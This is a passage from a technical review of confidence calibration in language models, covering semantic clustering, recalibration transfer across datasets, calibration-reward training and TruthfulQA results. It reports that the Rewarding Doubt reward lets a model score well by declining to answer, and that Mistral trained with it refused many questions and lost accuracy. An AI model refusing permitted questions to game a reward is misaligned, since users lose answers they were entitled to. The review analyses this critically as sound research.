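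The comparison may also overstate how well the language-model judge performs, because GPT-4.1 nano supplied the grades in every case. If it is too strict about paraphrases on certain questions, it will split equivalent samples into several clusters, which lowers confidence, and also reject right answers, which lowers measured accuracy. Low confidence will then coincide with apparent errors, which raises AUROC in the same way as the length bias that Santilli and colleagues describe. F1 makes different mistakes from the grader, so it doesn't get this benefit. We would need human grades to find out how much of the gap this explains.

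### Testing whether confidence follows meaning

Researchers can also use clusters to test confidence scores that don't come from sampling. Xia and colleagues argue that a good score should be the same for two wordings of one answer (stability) and different for answers with different meanings (sensitivity). For each question, they sample ten answers, have GPT-4o group them, and calculate the confidence in each answer.

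Stability is 1 minus the standard deviation of the scores within the largest cluster, averaged over questions. For sensitivity, let $D_{\text{between}}$ be the average absolute difference between scores in the largest cluster and scores in the smallest one, and $D_{\text{within}}$ the average difference between scores inside the largest cluster. Averaged over $N$ questions,

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl|D_{\text{between},i} - D_{\text{within},i}\bigr|.$$

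The study tested ten methods on 11 models and four datasets of short factual questions. The table shows the averages for five of the methods on PopQA.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, adjusted for length | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| The same score after Platt scaling | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| Probability of "true" when judging the answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
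| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.07 |
| Classifier that reads only the question | 0.08 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last method uses the model's internal activity to predict, before it writes anything, whether it will answer correctly. It has the lowest ECE in the table and nearly the highest AUROC, but it gives the same score to every answer to a question, right or wrong. Neither metric can detect this when it compares answers across different questions. In a simulation by Xia and colleagues, a score based only on each question's difficulty had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83.

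Platt scaling appears to make token probability much less sensitive while leaving its AUROC unchanged. Sensitivity is calculated from absolute differences between scores, so any map that squeezes the scores closer together lowers it, even if their order stays the same. Some of the low sensitivity values in the study may therefore reflect a narrow range of scores rather than a failure to distinguish between answers.

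Sensitivity also doesn't measure whether a score moves in the right direction. Llama-70B had a perfect sensitivity of 1.00 on a question about which type of lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, even though it stated a confidence of 1.00 for the wrong answer, "Convex", and 0.00 for the right one, "Concave lens".

Both measures depend on the clusters being correct. If the judge puts two wordings of the same answer in different clusters, a method that rightly gives them equal scores will seem insensitive. If the judge merges two different answers, a method that rightly gives them different scores will seem unstable. When all ten answers are in separate clusters, stability is 1 for every method, because the standard deviation of a single score is zero.

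### Why long answers end up in separate clusters

Long answers make that last case likely. Suppose two sampled answers cover the same points and agree on each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. Like the chance that every claim in a text is true, the probability of full agreement falls quickly as the number of points grows:

| Number of points | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
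| Probability of full agreement | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

These can still be very good answers. If each point is right with probability 0.975 and two answers never make the same mistake, they agree on a given point about 95% of the time. Two answers with 20 points then match completely in only about a third of cases, even though each is 97.5% true on average. Real answers usually match less often, since one biography may cover a person's childhood while another covers the career. When two such texts don't contradict each other, a yes-or-no verdict on whether they mean the same is of little use.

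If a strict judge puts 16 samples into 16 clusters, each cluster has a frequency of 1/16. Semantic entropy is $\ln 16$, and the confidence score is

$$\exp(-\ln 16) = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 0.06.$$

The 16 texts get the same score whether they are excellent summaries that differ in one detail or unrelated, made-up answers. If most questions produce this score, nearly all answers are tied, and recalibration can do little more than move them all to the base rate.

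A more lenient judge doesn't necessarily help. If it counts two answers as equivalent whenever they agree on the main point, it may put all 16 samples in one cluster with a confidence of 1, including those with invented details. Between these extremes, the result depends on how many differences the judge allows, and neither of the prompts described above sets a limit. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cover only short answers and that long-form generation would need a judge that can compare longer outputs.

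## What carries over from entity questions to other questions

A recalibration map amounts to a list of rules such as "when the raw score is 0.9, report 0.6". On a new dataset, that rule is correct only if answers with a raw score of 0.9 are again right 60% of the time. In general, a map transfers if answers with the same raw score are right equally often in both datasets:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\text{new}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{raw score} = c) = \Pr\nolimits_{\text{old}}(\text{correct} \mid \text{raw score} = c)$$

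This has to hold for every score $c$ that occurs in the new dataset. The two datasets can still differ in difficulty. In the two-score example, answers scored 0.9 were right 60% of the time, answers scored 0.8 were right 20% of the time, and the two scores were equally common. Suppose a harder dataset has the same accuracy at each score, but 80% of its answers score 0.8. The base rate falls from 40% to 28%, and the map is still exactly right because the raw scores fell along with the accuracy.

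The condition fails when a model gives nearly the same score to every question, because the accuracy at that score is then the base rate, which differs between datasets. So scores that discriminate poorly, like the stated confidence of the small models on PopQA, are likely to transfer poorly.

### How a changed base rate limits calibration

ECE can never be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and the base rate. Let $w_m$ be the share of answers in bin $m$. Then

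$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m w_m \bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr| \;\ge\; \Bigl|\sum_m w_m(\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m)\Bigr| = \bigl|\text{base rate} - \text{mean confidence}\bigr|.$$

ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, because overconfidence in one bin can cancel underconfidence in another when computing that gap, but not when computing ECE. For example, if a recalibration map gives nearly every answer a score of 0.20, and the model is right 60% of the time on a new dataset, ECE there is at least about 0.40.

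Suppose we apply the old map, which changes 0.9 to 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.2, to a new dataset where the two scores are again equally common. In this dataset, answers scored 0.9 are right 35% of the time and those scored 0.8 are right 30% of the time.

| Scores on the new dataset | Gap between mean confidence and base rate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.495 |
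| Old map: 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.255 |
| Old base rate for every answer: 0.4 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.225 |
| Map fitted on the new dataset: 0.35 and 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0.219 |

The old map is 0.25 too high for half of the answers and 0.10 too low for the other half, so its ECE is well above the minimum of 0.075. It does worse than a constant score of 0.4, because the difference between the two groups has nearly disappeared. AUROC has fallen from 0.71 to 0.53, and no increasing map can restore it.

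The claim that recalibration "loses its advantage" on new questions could therefore mean two things. It could mean that the transferred map is worse than a simple map fitted on a few graded answers from the new dataset. That is true here, but the transferred map still removes two-thirds of the raw error, so it helps anyone who has no graded answers. It could also mean that the transferred map is worse than the raw scores, which happens when the raw scores are already well calibrated. For example, if answers scored 0.9 were right 88% of the time and answers scored 0.8 were right 76% of the time, the raw ECE would be 0.03, and the transferred map would raise it to 0.42.

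### Temperature scaling on four sets of short answers

A change of dataset can hurt recalibration even when the answers keep the same form. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fitted temperature scaling on one of four short-answer question sets (TriviaQA, Natural Questions, WebQuestions and SQuAD) and applied it to the others. The raw confidence score was the average token probability. Another language model graded the answers, and a human check of 100 grades found one disagreement, so grading errors probably explain little of the result.

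For Llama-3.1-8B, using a temperature fitted on a different dataset raised ECE by an average of 0.089 compared with fitting it on the same dataset. The largest increase for any of three models was 0.216. Tan and colleagues attribute this to differences in accuracy between datasets, since the temperature depends on how often the model was right on the fitting questions.

They don't compare the transferred temperature with raw scores, but their other results allow an estimate. Llama's raw ECE averages 0.38 over the four datasets, and a locally fitted temperature reduces it to 0.06. Adding the average transfer loss gives about 0.15, or about 0.18 if that average includes the zero losses of temperatures tested on the dataset they were fitted on. So a transferred temperature seems to remove more than half of the raw error but leave at least twice as much error as a local one. Individual cases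 may be worse. On TriviaQA, where Llama's raw ECE is only 0.17, a loss close to the maximum would make calibration worse than it was with raw scores.

The method that Tan and colleagues propose uses no graded answers, so it can't be fitted to a particular dataset's base rate. It takes an assistant model's answer and averages the probabilities that the corresponding base model gives to the same tokens. Because running a second model takes extra compute, they also train a linear function that converts the assistant's final internal state into an approximation of the base model's. When they trained this function on one dataset's questions and applied it to another's, ECE barely changed, with an average difference of 0.0005.

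But a method can transfer without loss and still have a large error, so stable calibration across datasets is useful mainly if the error was low to begin with. For Llama, the ECE of this version was 0.04 on TriviaQA, 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.31 on SQuAD. The average over the four datasets was 0.20, slightly above the estimate for the transferred temperature.

### An audit across eight kinds of task

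Afrin and Shihab (2026) ran a much broader test in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*. They studied language models that grade another model's answers by stating the probability that each is correct. They fitted maps on one task and tested them on another, for 1,176 combinations of grader, answering model and pair of tasks. The eight tasks differ in form as well as subject, and include mathematics, multiple choice, yes-or-no questions, code and summaries.

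In the main experiment, eight small graders scored answers from one model. Afrin and Shihab fitted each recalibration map on 24 graded answers from one task. For comparison, they also fitted maps on 16 graded answers from the new task. Without recalibration, the expected calibration error was 0.393.

| Map | Change in Brier score from raw | ECE | Share of transfers with a worse Brier score than raw |
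|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, from another task | −0.147 | 0.281 | 13% |
| Platt scaling, from another task | −0.052 | 0.371 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression, from another task | −0.078 | 0.349 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling, from the seven other tasks together | −0.163 | 0.271 | 17% |
| Temperature scaling, from 16 answers on the new task | −0.171 | 0.254 | 9% |
| Platt scaling, from 16 answers on the new task | −0.136 | 0.257 | 12% |

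Platt scaling was by far the best map on PopQA when Zhao and colleagues fitted and tested it on the same dataset, but here it transfers worse than temperature scaling, probably because its extra parameter lets it move all scores to the base rate of the fitting task. In a fifth of the fits, the slope was below 0.01, so the map gave practically every answer that base rate. Temperature scaling can't move a score across 0.5, which limits both how closely it can fit the old task and how much harm it can do on a new one. With only 24 answers per fit, some of Platt scaling's disadvantage may also be noise.

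The results also depend on how good the raw scores are. Four stronger graders with 7 to 9 billion parameters had a raw Brier score of 0.299, compared with 0.414 for the original eight. Platt scaling from another task made their Brier score worse in 55% of transfers, by 0.018 on average, while Platt scaling from 16 local answers improved it by 0.118. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only commercial model in the audit, had the best raw Brier score, 0.232, and transferred Platt scaling worsened it by 0.052. In these cases, users would do better to keep the raw scores than to use recalibration from another task.

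A lower Brier score doesn't guarantee better decisions either. Afrin and Shihab tested a rule that accepts an answer if its confidence is at least 0.5 and otherwise abstains, with abstaining penalized half as much as an error. A Platt map fitted on the other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37%. The average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

These results don't isolate the effect of answer length, because the code and summary tasks differ from the entity questions in many other ways. Each task also has only 40 questions, and the answering models are very small. The graders assess another model's answers, so the findings may not apply exactly to a model's confidence in its own.

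### What the difference in accuracy can predict

Someone who wants to reuse a map might first check whether the model is about as accurate on the new questions as on the old ones. Afrin and Shihab extend the base-rate bound to this check. If the map's mean confidence matches the base rate on the old dataset, then on the new one

$$\text{calibration error} \;\ge\; |\text{change in accuracy}| - |\text{change in mean recalibrated confidence}|.$$

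If accuracy falls sharply on a new dataset and confidence doesn't fall to match, the scores are miscalibrated. But similar accuracy doesn't prove that the recalibration map works. Suppose the map gives half of the answers in every dataset a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.75, and these scores are perfectly calibrated on the old dataset. On one new dataset, the accuracy at each score is the same as before. On another, the accuracies are reversed, so answers at 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers at 0.75 are right 25% of the time. The model is right on half the questions in all three datasets, but the calibration error is zero on the first new dataset and 0.5 on the second.

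The accuracy gap was also a weak predictor in practice. Its correlation with the change in Brier score under Platt scaling was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and only 0.09 when a different model wrote the answers. The error of the raw scores on the 16 graded answers predicted the error after recalibration more reliably.

Afrin and Shihab also turn the bound into a statistical test that can reject a map but never approve one. The test estimates each quantity in the bound from graded samples and subtracts a margin for sampling error. With 16 answers from each task, the margins add up to about 2.7, but accuracy can't change by more than 1, so the test can't reject anything. With 1,024 answers from each task, the test detected only 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded 0.10. Sixteen graded answers are much more useful for fitting a new temperature than for testing an existing map.

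No method can guarantee calibration on the new dataset without either graded answers from it or an assumption about how the datasets are related. Suppose all the new answers look the same and have the same raw score. They may be right 25% of the time or 75% of the time, and only grades can distinguish these cases. Any score a method gives will be off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

If questions with similar text and scores have the same accuracy in both datasets, recalibration only requires giving more weight to the old answers that resemble the new ones. This worked in simulations in which Afrin and Shihab made that condition true. It changed nothing on the real tasks, because there were no suitable old answers to weight more heavily. The questions shared so little vocabulary that a simple classifier could nearly always tell which task a question came from.

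### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Calibration training avoids some of these limits because it changes the model, which can improve discrimination as well as calibration. It usually uses reinforcement learning, in which the model answers training questions and is updated according to the reward each answer receives. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a confident error receives the same reward as a hesitant one.

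RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) therefore adds a penalty for the squared gap between stated confidence $c$ and the grade $y$:

$$r = y - (c-y)^2$$

If an answer has probability $q$ of being right and the model states confidence $c$, the expected reward is $q^2 - (c-q)^2$. This is highest when $c = q$, meaning the model states its true chance of being right. The expected reward is then $q^2$, so answers that are more likely to be right get a higher reward. It is 0.36 for an answer with $q = 0.6$ and 0.09 for one with $q = 0.3$.

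Rewarding Doubt scores only the stated confidence, using a logarithmic rule:

$$r = y\ln c + (1-y)\ln(1-c)$$

In practice, the method caps the penalty. The best confidence is again $c = q$, but this reward gives the model no reason to prefer correct answers. An answer with $q = 0.6$ earns at most −0.67, while a certainly wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns about 0. A model can therefore score well by declining to answer and reporting a confidence of 0.

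Yu and colleagues leave out stated confidence altogether. Their method, Calibration with Semantic Reward (CSR), samples eight answers to each training question and rewards right answers for agreeing with the others and wrong answers for disagreeing. Let $a_j$ be the share of the other seven samples that mean the same as sample $j$, according to the semantic-equivalence judge. The reward is

$$r_j = y_j + \lambda\,\bigl[\,y_j a_j + (1-y_j)(1-a_j)\,\bigr].$$

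Suppose $\lambda = 1$, and three samples give the right name while five give the same wrong one. Each right sample gets $1 + 2/7$, or 1.29, and each wrong one gets $1 - 4/7$, or 0.43. If the five wrong samples had each given a different name, each would have gotten 1. Training therefore reduces repeated errors, which are the main reason agreement among samples can be too high.

The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.8 and rises to 1.2 during training. When a single right answer appears among scattered wrong ones, the right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were above 1 at the start, training would discourage the only correct answer. When Yu and colleagues removed the reward for correctness and kept only the term in brackets, Llama's accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training questions.

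### From mathematics to trivia

*CALIBER* tests whether such training transfers between very different subjects. All training questions are math problems with numerical answers, and the test sets include TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The method extends RLCR by asking the model for two confidence scores, one before it reasons and one after it answers. The reward compares the first score with the share of the model's samples that are correct, and the second with the grade of its answer. The table shows ECE and then AUROC for the second score, in one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion.

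| Model and dataset | Accuracy after CALIBER training | Before calibration training | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 78% | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.028 / 0.806 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.082 / 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 / 0.592 | 0.546 / 0.655 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, mathematics | 82% | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.022 / 0.797 |
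| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 / 0.597 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.111 / 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 / 0.583 | 0.437 / 0.670 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

Both methods improve ECE and AUROC on every dataset, so training on mathematics clearly helps on entity questions too. But calibration carries over only partly. After CALIBER training, ECE is three to five times as high on TriviaQA as on mathematics, and more than ten times as high on SimpleQA. The mathematics figures are slightly better than they should be, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which stage of training to report.

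The base-rate bound puts the 7B model's mean confidence on mathematics within 0.028 of its accuracy, so its confidence there is at least 0.75. On SimpleQA, the bound puts mean confidence within 0.296 of the model's accuracy of 0.05, so its confidence is at most 0.35. The model therefore lowered its confidence by at least 0.40 on the harder questions, but its accuracy fell by 0.73.

Another training method in the same study, which asked for a confidence only before reasoning, produced nearly constant scores. On mathematics, the training subject, the 30B model's ECE was 0.023, almost as low as with CALIBER, but its AUROC was 0.508. On SimpleQA, its ECE rose to 0.756, close to the fall of 0.78 in accuracy. The difference in AUROC on mathematics was a warning of this problem that ECE barely showed.

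Another experiment in *CALIBER* shows that a good ECE on the training subject may be a poor guide to how well calibration transfers. *CALIBER* swapped the two training targets, so the early score was trained to match the grade of a single answer and the later score to match the share of correct samples. The 7B model's ECE on mathematics hardly changed, at 0.024 with the swapped targets and 0.028 with the original ones. On SimpleQA, its ECE was 0.529 with the swapped targets and 0.296 with the original ones.

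Whether the transfer succeeds also depends on the baseline. On TriviaQA, the 7B model's Brier score after CALIBER training was 0.173, better than the 0.233 from a constant confidence equal to its accuracy there. On SimpleQA, training improved its Brier score from 0.585 to 0.163, but this was still worse than the 0.048 from a constant confidence of 0.05. A few graded SimpleQA answers would be enough to estimate that constant, though it wouldn't help anyone choose which answers to trust.

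### From HotpotQA to web questions

Yu and colleagues trained every method on the same 10,000 HotpotQA questions and tested on HotpotQA, TriviaQA, NQ-Open and MS MARCO. Of these, only MS MARCO has many sentence-length answers. The table shows the model's ECE before and after CSR training, with the reduction in brackets. Confidence comes from semantic entropy over 16 samples in both cases.

| Model | HotpotQA | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MS MARCO |
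|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.295 → 0.098 (67%) | 0.077 → 0.067 (13%) | 0.119 → 0.110 (7%) | 0.200 → 0.157 (21%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.305 → 0.115 (62%) | 0.188 → 0.086 (55%) | 0.249 → 0.087 (65%) | 0.295 → 0.156 (47%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.256 → 0.097 (62%) | 0.095 → 0.075 (21%) | 0.151 → 0.097 (35%) | 0.301 → 0.251 (17%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.353 → 0.143 (59%) | 0.182 → 0.087 (52%) | 0.259 → 0.136 (47%) | 0.300 → 0.230 (23%) |
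| Qwen3-32B | 0.270 → 0.130 (52%) | 0.106 → 0.064 (39%) | 0.169 → 0.119 (30%) | 0.239 → 0.207 (13%) |

CSR lowers ECE in all 20 cases, but nearly always by a smaller percentage on the new datasets than on HotpotQA. For the original Llama model, the reduction is 21% on MS MARCO and even smaller on the two datasets with short answers. Changing the dataset is therefore enough to shrink the gain, even when the answers are still names. Llama's reduction on TriviaQA is small partly because its error started low.

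The other four models also suggest that sentence answers are harder. Each has its smallest reduction in error on MS MARCO. For all five models, the error remaining after training is highest on that dataset and AUROC is lowest. CSR still improves the ranking of MS MARCO answers. For the three smaller models, AUROC rises by about 0.06 on average, as much as on the other two new datasets, so the ranking benefit seems to persist when some of the answers are sentences.

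The other training methods keep much less of their benefit on new datasets. The figures below are changes relative to the original model, which Yu and colleagues averaged over the three smaller models.

| Training method | ECE reduction, HotpotQA | ECE reduction, other datasets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 5% | −9% | +6% | −1% |
| Rewarding Doubt | 50% | 7% | +11% | 0% |
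| RLCR | 27% | 2% | −9% | −9% |
| CSR | 64% | 31% | +17% | +8% |

This comparison somewhat favors CSR. The original models and CSR use agreement among 16 samples, while RLCR and Rewarding Doubt output a confidence for one answer, so part of the difference comes from the kind of score rather than the training. RLCR was also trained on questions with Wikipedia passages but tested on questions without them. When Yu and colleagues supplied passages to Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR did better than the original model on two new sets of multi-step questions. CSR was still ahead on average, but training on correctness alone came close, with an average ECE of 0.094 compared with 0.085 for CSR.

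Rewarding Doubt's results show the weakness of its reward. After training with this reward, Mistral declined to answer 35% of HotpotQA questions and 28% of NQ-Open questions, and the grader counted each refusal as an error. On MS MARCO, its ECE improved from 0.301 to 0.188, but its accuracy fell from 38% to 18%. Its AUROC there went from 0.709 to 0.701, so its confidence was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

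Fitting confidence scores to graded answers from the target dataset remains hard to beat on ECE. Yu and colleagues trained a random forest classifier to predict correctness from the word overlap among samples and their token probabilities, scoring each question with a forest fitted on other test questions. With the original Llama model, this gave an ECE of 0.025 on MS MARCO, compared with 0.157 for CSR training without such a fit. But the forest was worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.61 compared with 0.76 for CSR. Applying the forest to samples from the CSR-trained model improved its AUROC to 0.69, with an ECE of 0.033.

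MS MARCO is only a partial test of longer answers. The prompt asks for a concise reply, and Qwen2.5's replies after CSR training averaged at most 12 tokens across the four datasets. MS MARCO also differs from HotpotQA in ways unrelated to length. Its reference answers come from web passages that the models didn't see, so the judge may grade a good reply as wrong because it differs from the reference. Comparing name answers with sentence answers within MS MARCO would help separate the effect of length from these other differences, but Yu and colleagues report only the combined results.

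## What happens on TruthfulQA

Most TruthfulQA answers are sentences, so papers often use the dataset to check whether calibration carries over from trivia. But TruthfulQA also differs from trivia datasets in its questions and grading, and either difference could change the results.

### Construction and grading

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. The questions are meant to draw out "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model produces because they are common in its training data. Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would get wrong and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3. They dropped every question that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly over several samples, which left 437, and then wrote another 380 without testing them.

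This filter matters for confidence scores based on agreement because when GPT-3's samples all agree on one of the 437 filtered questions, they are probably all wrong. The filter may also work against other models trained on similar text, though less strongly.

Each question has a set of true reference answers, a set of false ones and a supporting source. The standard is literal truth, so a claim that holds only within a belief system, such as astrology, counts as false. Two outside researchers checked the questions, and their results suggest that they disagree with at most 6–7% of the reference answers.

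An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to every question gets a perfect truthfulness score. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether answers were informative. The best GPT-3 setup was truthful on 58% of questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. A person with internet access was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%.

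The base rate for the same GPT-3 answers is 0.58 under one rule and 0.21 under the other, so confidence scores calibrated under the first rule would be 0.37 too high on average under the second.

Researchers using TruthfulQA can choose among several graders. Lin and colleagues graded answers by hand and also trained a version of GPT-3 that matched human verdicts on truthfulness 90–96% of the time. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for false statements by language models, lists three other automatic measures, BLEURT, ROUGE and BLEU, which compare an answer with the references. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the model picks one option and the grader checks only the letter, so a calibration result on that version doesn't cover sentence answers.

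### The same falsehood in every sample

One of the questions is "What happens if you smash a mirror?" The answer from the smallest GPT-3 model that Lin and colleagues tested was "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative. A larger model's answer was that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest model's was that you would have seven years of bad luck.

Suppose we draw ten samples from a model like the largest one. Nine are versions of "seven years of bad luck" and one is "the glass breaks." A good semantic-equivalence judge puts the nine in one cluster, so the false answer gets a confidence score of 0.9. Drawing more samples would only confirm that the model nearly always gives this answer.

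This happens because models are trained to predict text. If nine out of ten texts answer this question with the superstition, 0.9 is the right probability for predicting text. On most trivia questions, the answer people write most often is also the true one, but Lin and colleagues chose questions for which it may not be.

Recalibration can correct the average confidence but can't identify which answers are misconceptions. Suppose a recalibration map fitted on trivia turns an agreement of 0.9 into a confidence of 0.8. Suppose also that the model answers 100 TruthfulQA questions with an agreement of 0.9, repeating a true answer to 50 and a misconception to the other 50. The trivia map's score of 0.8 is then 0.3 too high, because only half the answers are true. A new map fitted on TruthfulQA would give all 100 answers a score of 0.5, which is calibrated, but the false answer about bad luck would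 get the same score as a correct answer about watermelon seeds.

In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among 20 samples for five open models. They also tested the models on SQuAD 2.0, which asks questions about a passage, and the multiple-choice set MMLU.

| Dataset | Mean agreement | Accuracy | AUROC of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.891 | 0.719 | 0.652 |
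| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.884 | 0.564 | 0.647 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.808 | 0.493 | 0.642 |

On TruthfulQA, agreement is 0.32 higher than accuracy, so repeated errors are common. The gap is the same on SQuAD 2.0 and was slightly larger for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA's entity questions, so high agreement on wrong answers is not specific to TruthfulQA. A model can repeat a wrong answer even when it isn't a popular misconception. Agreement also ranks answers about equally well on all three datasets.

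### Platt and temperature scaling on both datasets

Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026) make the most direct comparison of recalibration on trivia and TruthfulQA in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*. Their method scores individual claims, but they also applied Platt and temperature scaling to the length-adjusted likelihood of whole answers. The table gives ECE for the five models under both scaling methods.

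| Model | TriviaQA: raw | Platt | Temperature | TruthfulQA: raw | Platt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.046 | 0.013 | 0.045 | 0.386 | 0.363 | 0.154 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.241 | 0.176 | 0.057 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.310 | 0.142 | 0.044 | 0.187 | 0.363 | 0.066 |
| GPT-4 | 0.101 | 0.232 | 0.105 | 0.325 | 0.352 | 0.230 |
| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.277 | 0.366 | 0.118 |

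For Llama, Platt scaling nearly eliminates calibration error on TriviaQA but barely reduces it on TruthfulQA. This looks like strong evidence that recalibration fails on misconceptions. Abbasli and colleagues likewise describe the TruthfulQA failures as models confidently stating false claims.

Their other figures suggest the opposite. They report the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the average error rate among accepted answers as the system goes from accepting only its most confident answers to accepting all of them. If confidence ranks answers no better than chance, this area is roughly the overall error rate. For Llama on TruthfulQA, it is between 0.001 and 0.007 under every method, so the grader seems to have marked more than 99% of the answers correct.

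The Brier scores support this. Mistral's score is 0.007 after temperature scaling. If its confidence is about 0.94, each wrong answer has a squared error of almost 0.9, so fewer than 1% of its answers can be wrong.

Almost every answer counts as right, so Llama, whose raw confidence averages about 0.61, is underconfident by these grades. Temperature scaling helps by raising the average to about 0.85, but a constant score of 0.99 would do better than either map.

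Platt scaling should have produced a near-constant score like that, since its intercept can move every score close to 1. Instead, it left an error of about 0.36 for three of the five models and made Qwen's scores much worse. Abbasli and colleagues say they fitted the maps on a held-out part of the training split. Either the fit failed or the grades used for fitting were very different from those used for testing. Platt scaling also more than doubled the error of both GPT models on TriviaQA, so the fits on that dataset may be faulty too.

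The AUROC figures for TruthfulQA are inconclusive. There are about 400 test questions and the error rate is below 1%, so each figure depends on only a few wrong answers, which may be why they range from 0.151 to 0.924. Some figures also change under temperature scaling, which can't happen if the scaling only rescales one score per answer.

The claim-level method has an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on TriviaQA and 0.412 on TruthfulQA. Abbasli and colleagues attribute the second figure to systematically wrong claims, but the risk-coverage area is again only 0.002. Their baseline HalluMeasure, an automatic claim checker, has an ECE of 0.997 for the same model. It apparently rejected almost every answer that the grader accepted, so at least one of the checker and the grader was nearly always wrong. The study is therefore poor evidence about misconceptions, however good the answers actually were.

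Even the good result on TriviaQA is little evidence that the confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones. After Platt scaling, Llama's Brier score there is 0.249 and its AUROC is 0.495, about what a constant score of 0.5 would get.

### Twenty-one scores from token probabilities

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026) had the opposite imbalance in *TRACE*. Their grader accepted only 86 of Qwen2.5-7B's 817 answers, or 10.5%. They point out that giving every answer a confidence of 0.105 therefore yields a Brier score of 0.0942.

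TRACE tries to avoid the dilution that comes from averaging over tokens. At each token, it records the surprisal (the negative log of the chosen token's probability) and the entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens). It then computes a risk

$$R = 0.40\,D + 0.40\,M + 0.20\,L,$$

where $D$ is the entropy with more weight on early tokens, $M$ is the highest entropy in any four-token window, and $L$ is the total surprisal partly adjusted for length. The confidence score is $e^{-R}$. A second version, TRACE+, fits a logistic regression to several such features on graded answers.

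Xu and colleagues compared both with 19 other scores. Three of these use beam search, which keeps several candidate answers while the model writes. TokenSAR and MARS give more weight to tokens that matter to the meaning. Xu and colleagues calculated the Brier scores after recalibrating on a held-out part of the same dataset, and they averaged all figures over 20 random splits.

| Confidence score | TriviaQA: Brier / AUROC | TruthfulQA: Brier / AUROC |
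|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first token | 0.188 / 0.806 | 0.094 / 0.590 |
| Mean token probability | 0.206 / 0.774 | 0.094 / 0.615 |
| Likelihood adjusted for length | 0.198 / 0.783 | 0.094 / 0.619 |
| Probability of the whole string | 0.182 / 0.811 | 0.093 / 0.619 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.186 / 0.795 | 0.094 / 0.585 |
| Share of high-probability tokens | 0.214 / 0.719 | 0.093 / 0.610 |
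| Mean entropy | 0.188 / 0.796 | 0.093 / 0.626 |
| Highest entropy | 0.180 / 0.820 | 0.093 / 0.613 |
| Entropy of the first few tokens | 0.182 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.629 |
| Entropy of the last few tokens | 0.212 / 0.722 | 0.094 / 0.553 |
| Entropy in the least certain window | 0.176 / 0.822 | 0.093 / 0.625 |
| Variance of entropy | 0.198 / 0.775 | 0.093 / 0.624 |
| Slope of entropy | 0.196 / 0.235 | 0.094 / 0.435 |
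| Slope of token probability | 0.205 / 0.254 | 0.094 / 0.439 |
| Lead of the best beam | 0.219 / 0.701 | 0.094 / 0.537 |
| Concentration of beam probabilities | 0.208 / 0.738 | 0.094 / 0.550 |
| Entropy of the beams | 0.209 / 0.734 | 0.094 / 0.550 |
| TokenSAR | 0.193 / 0.793 | 0.093 / 0.661 |
| MARS | 0.189 / 0.802 | 0.093 / 0.645 |
| TRACE | 0.168 / 0.835 | 0.092 / 0.641 |
| TRACE+ | 0.160 / 0.847 | 0.091 / 0.654 |

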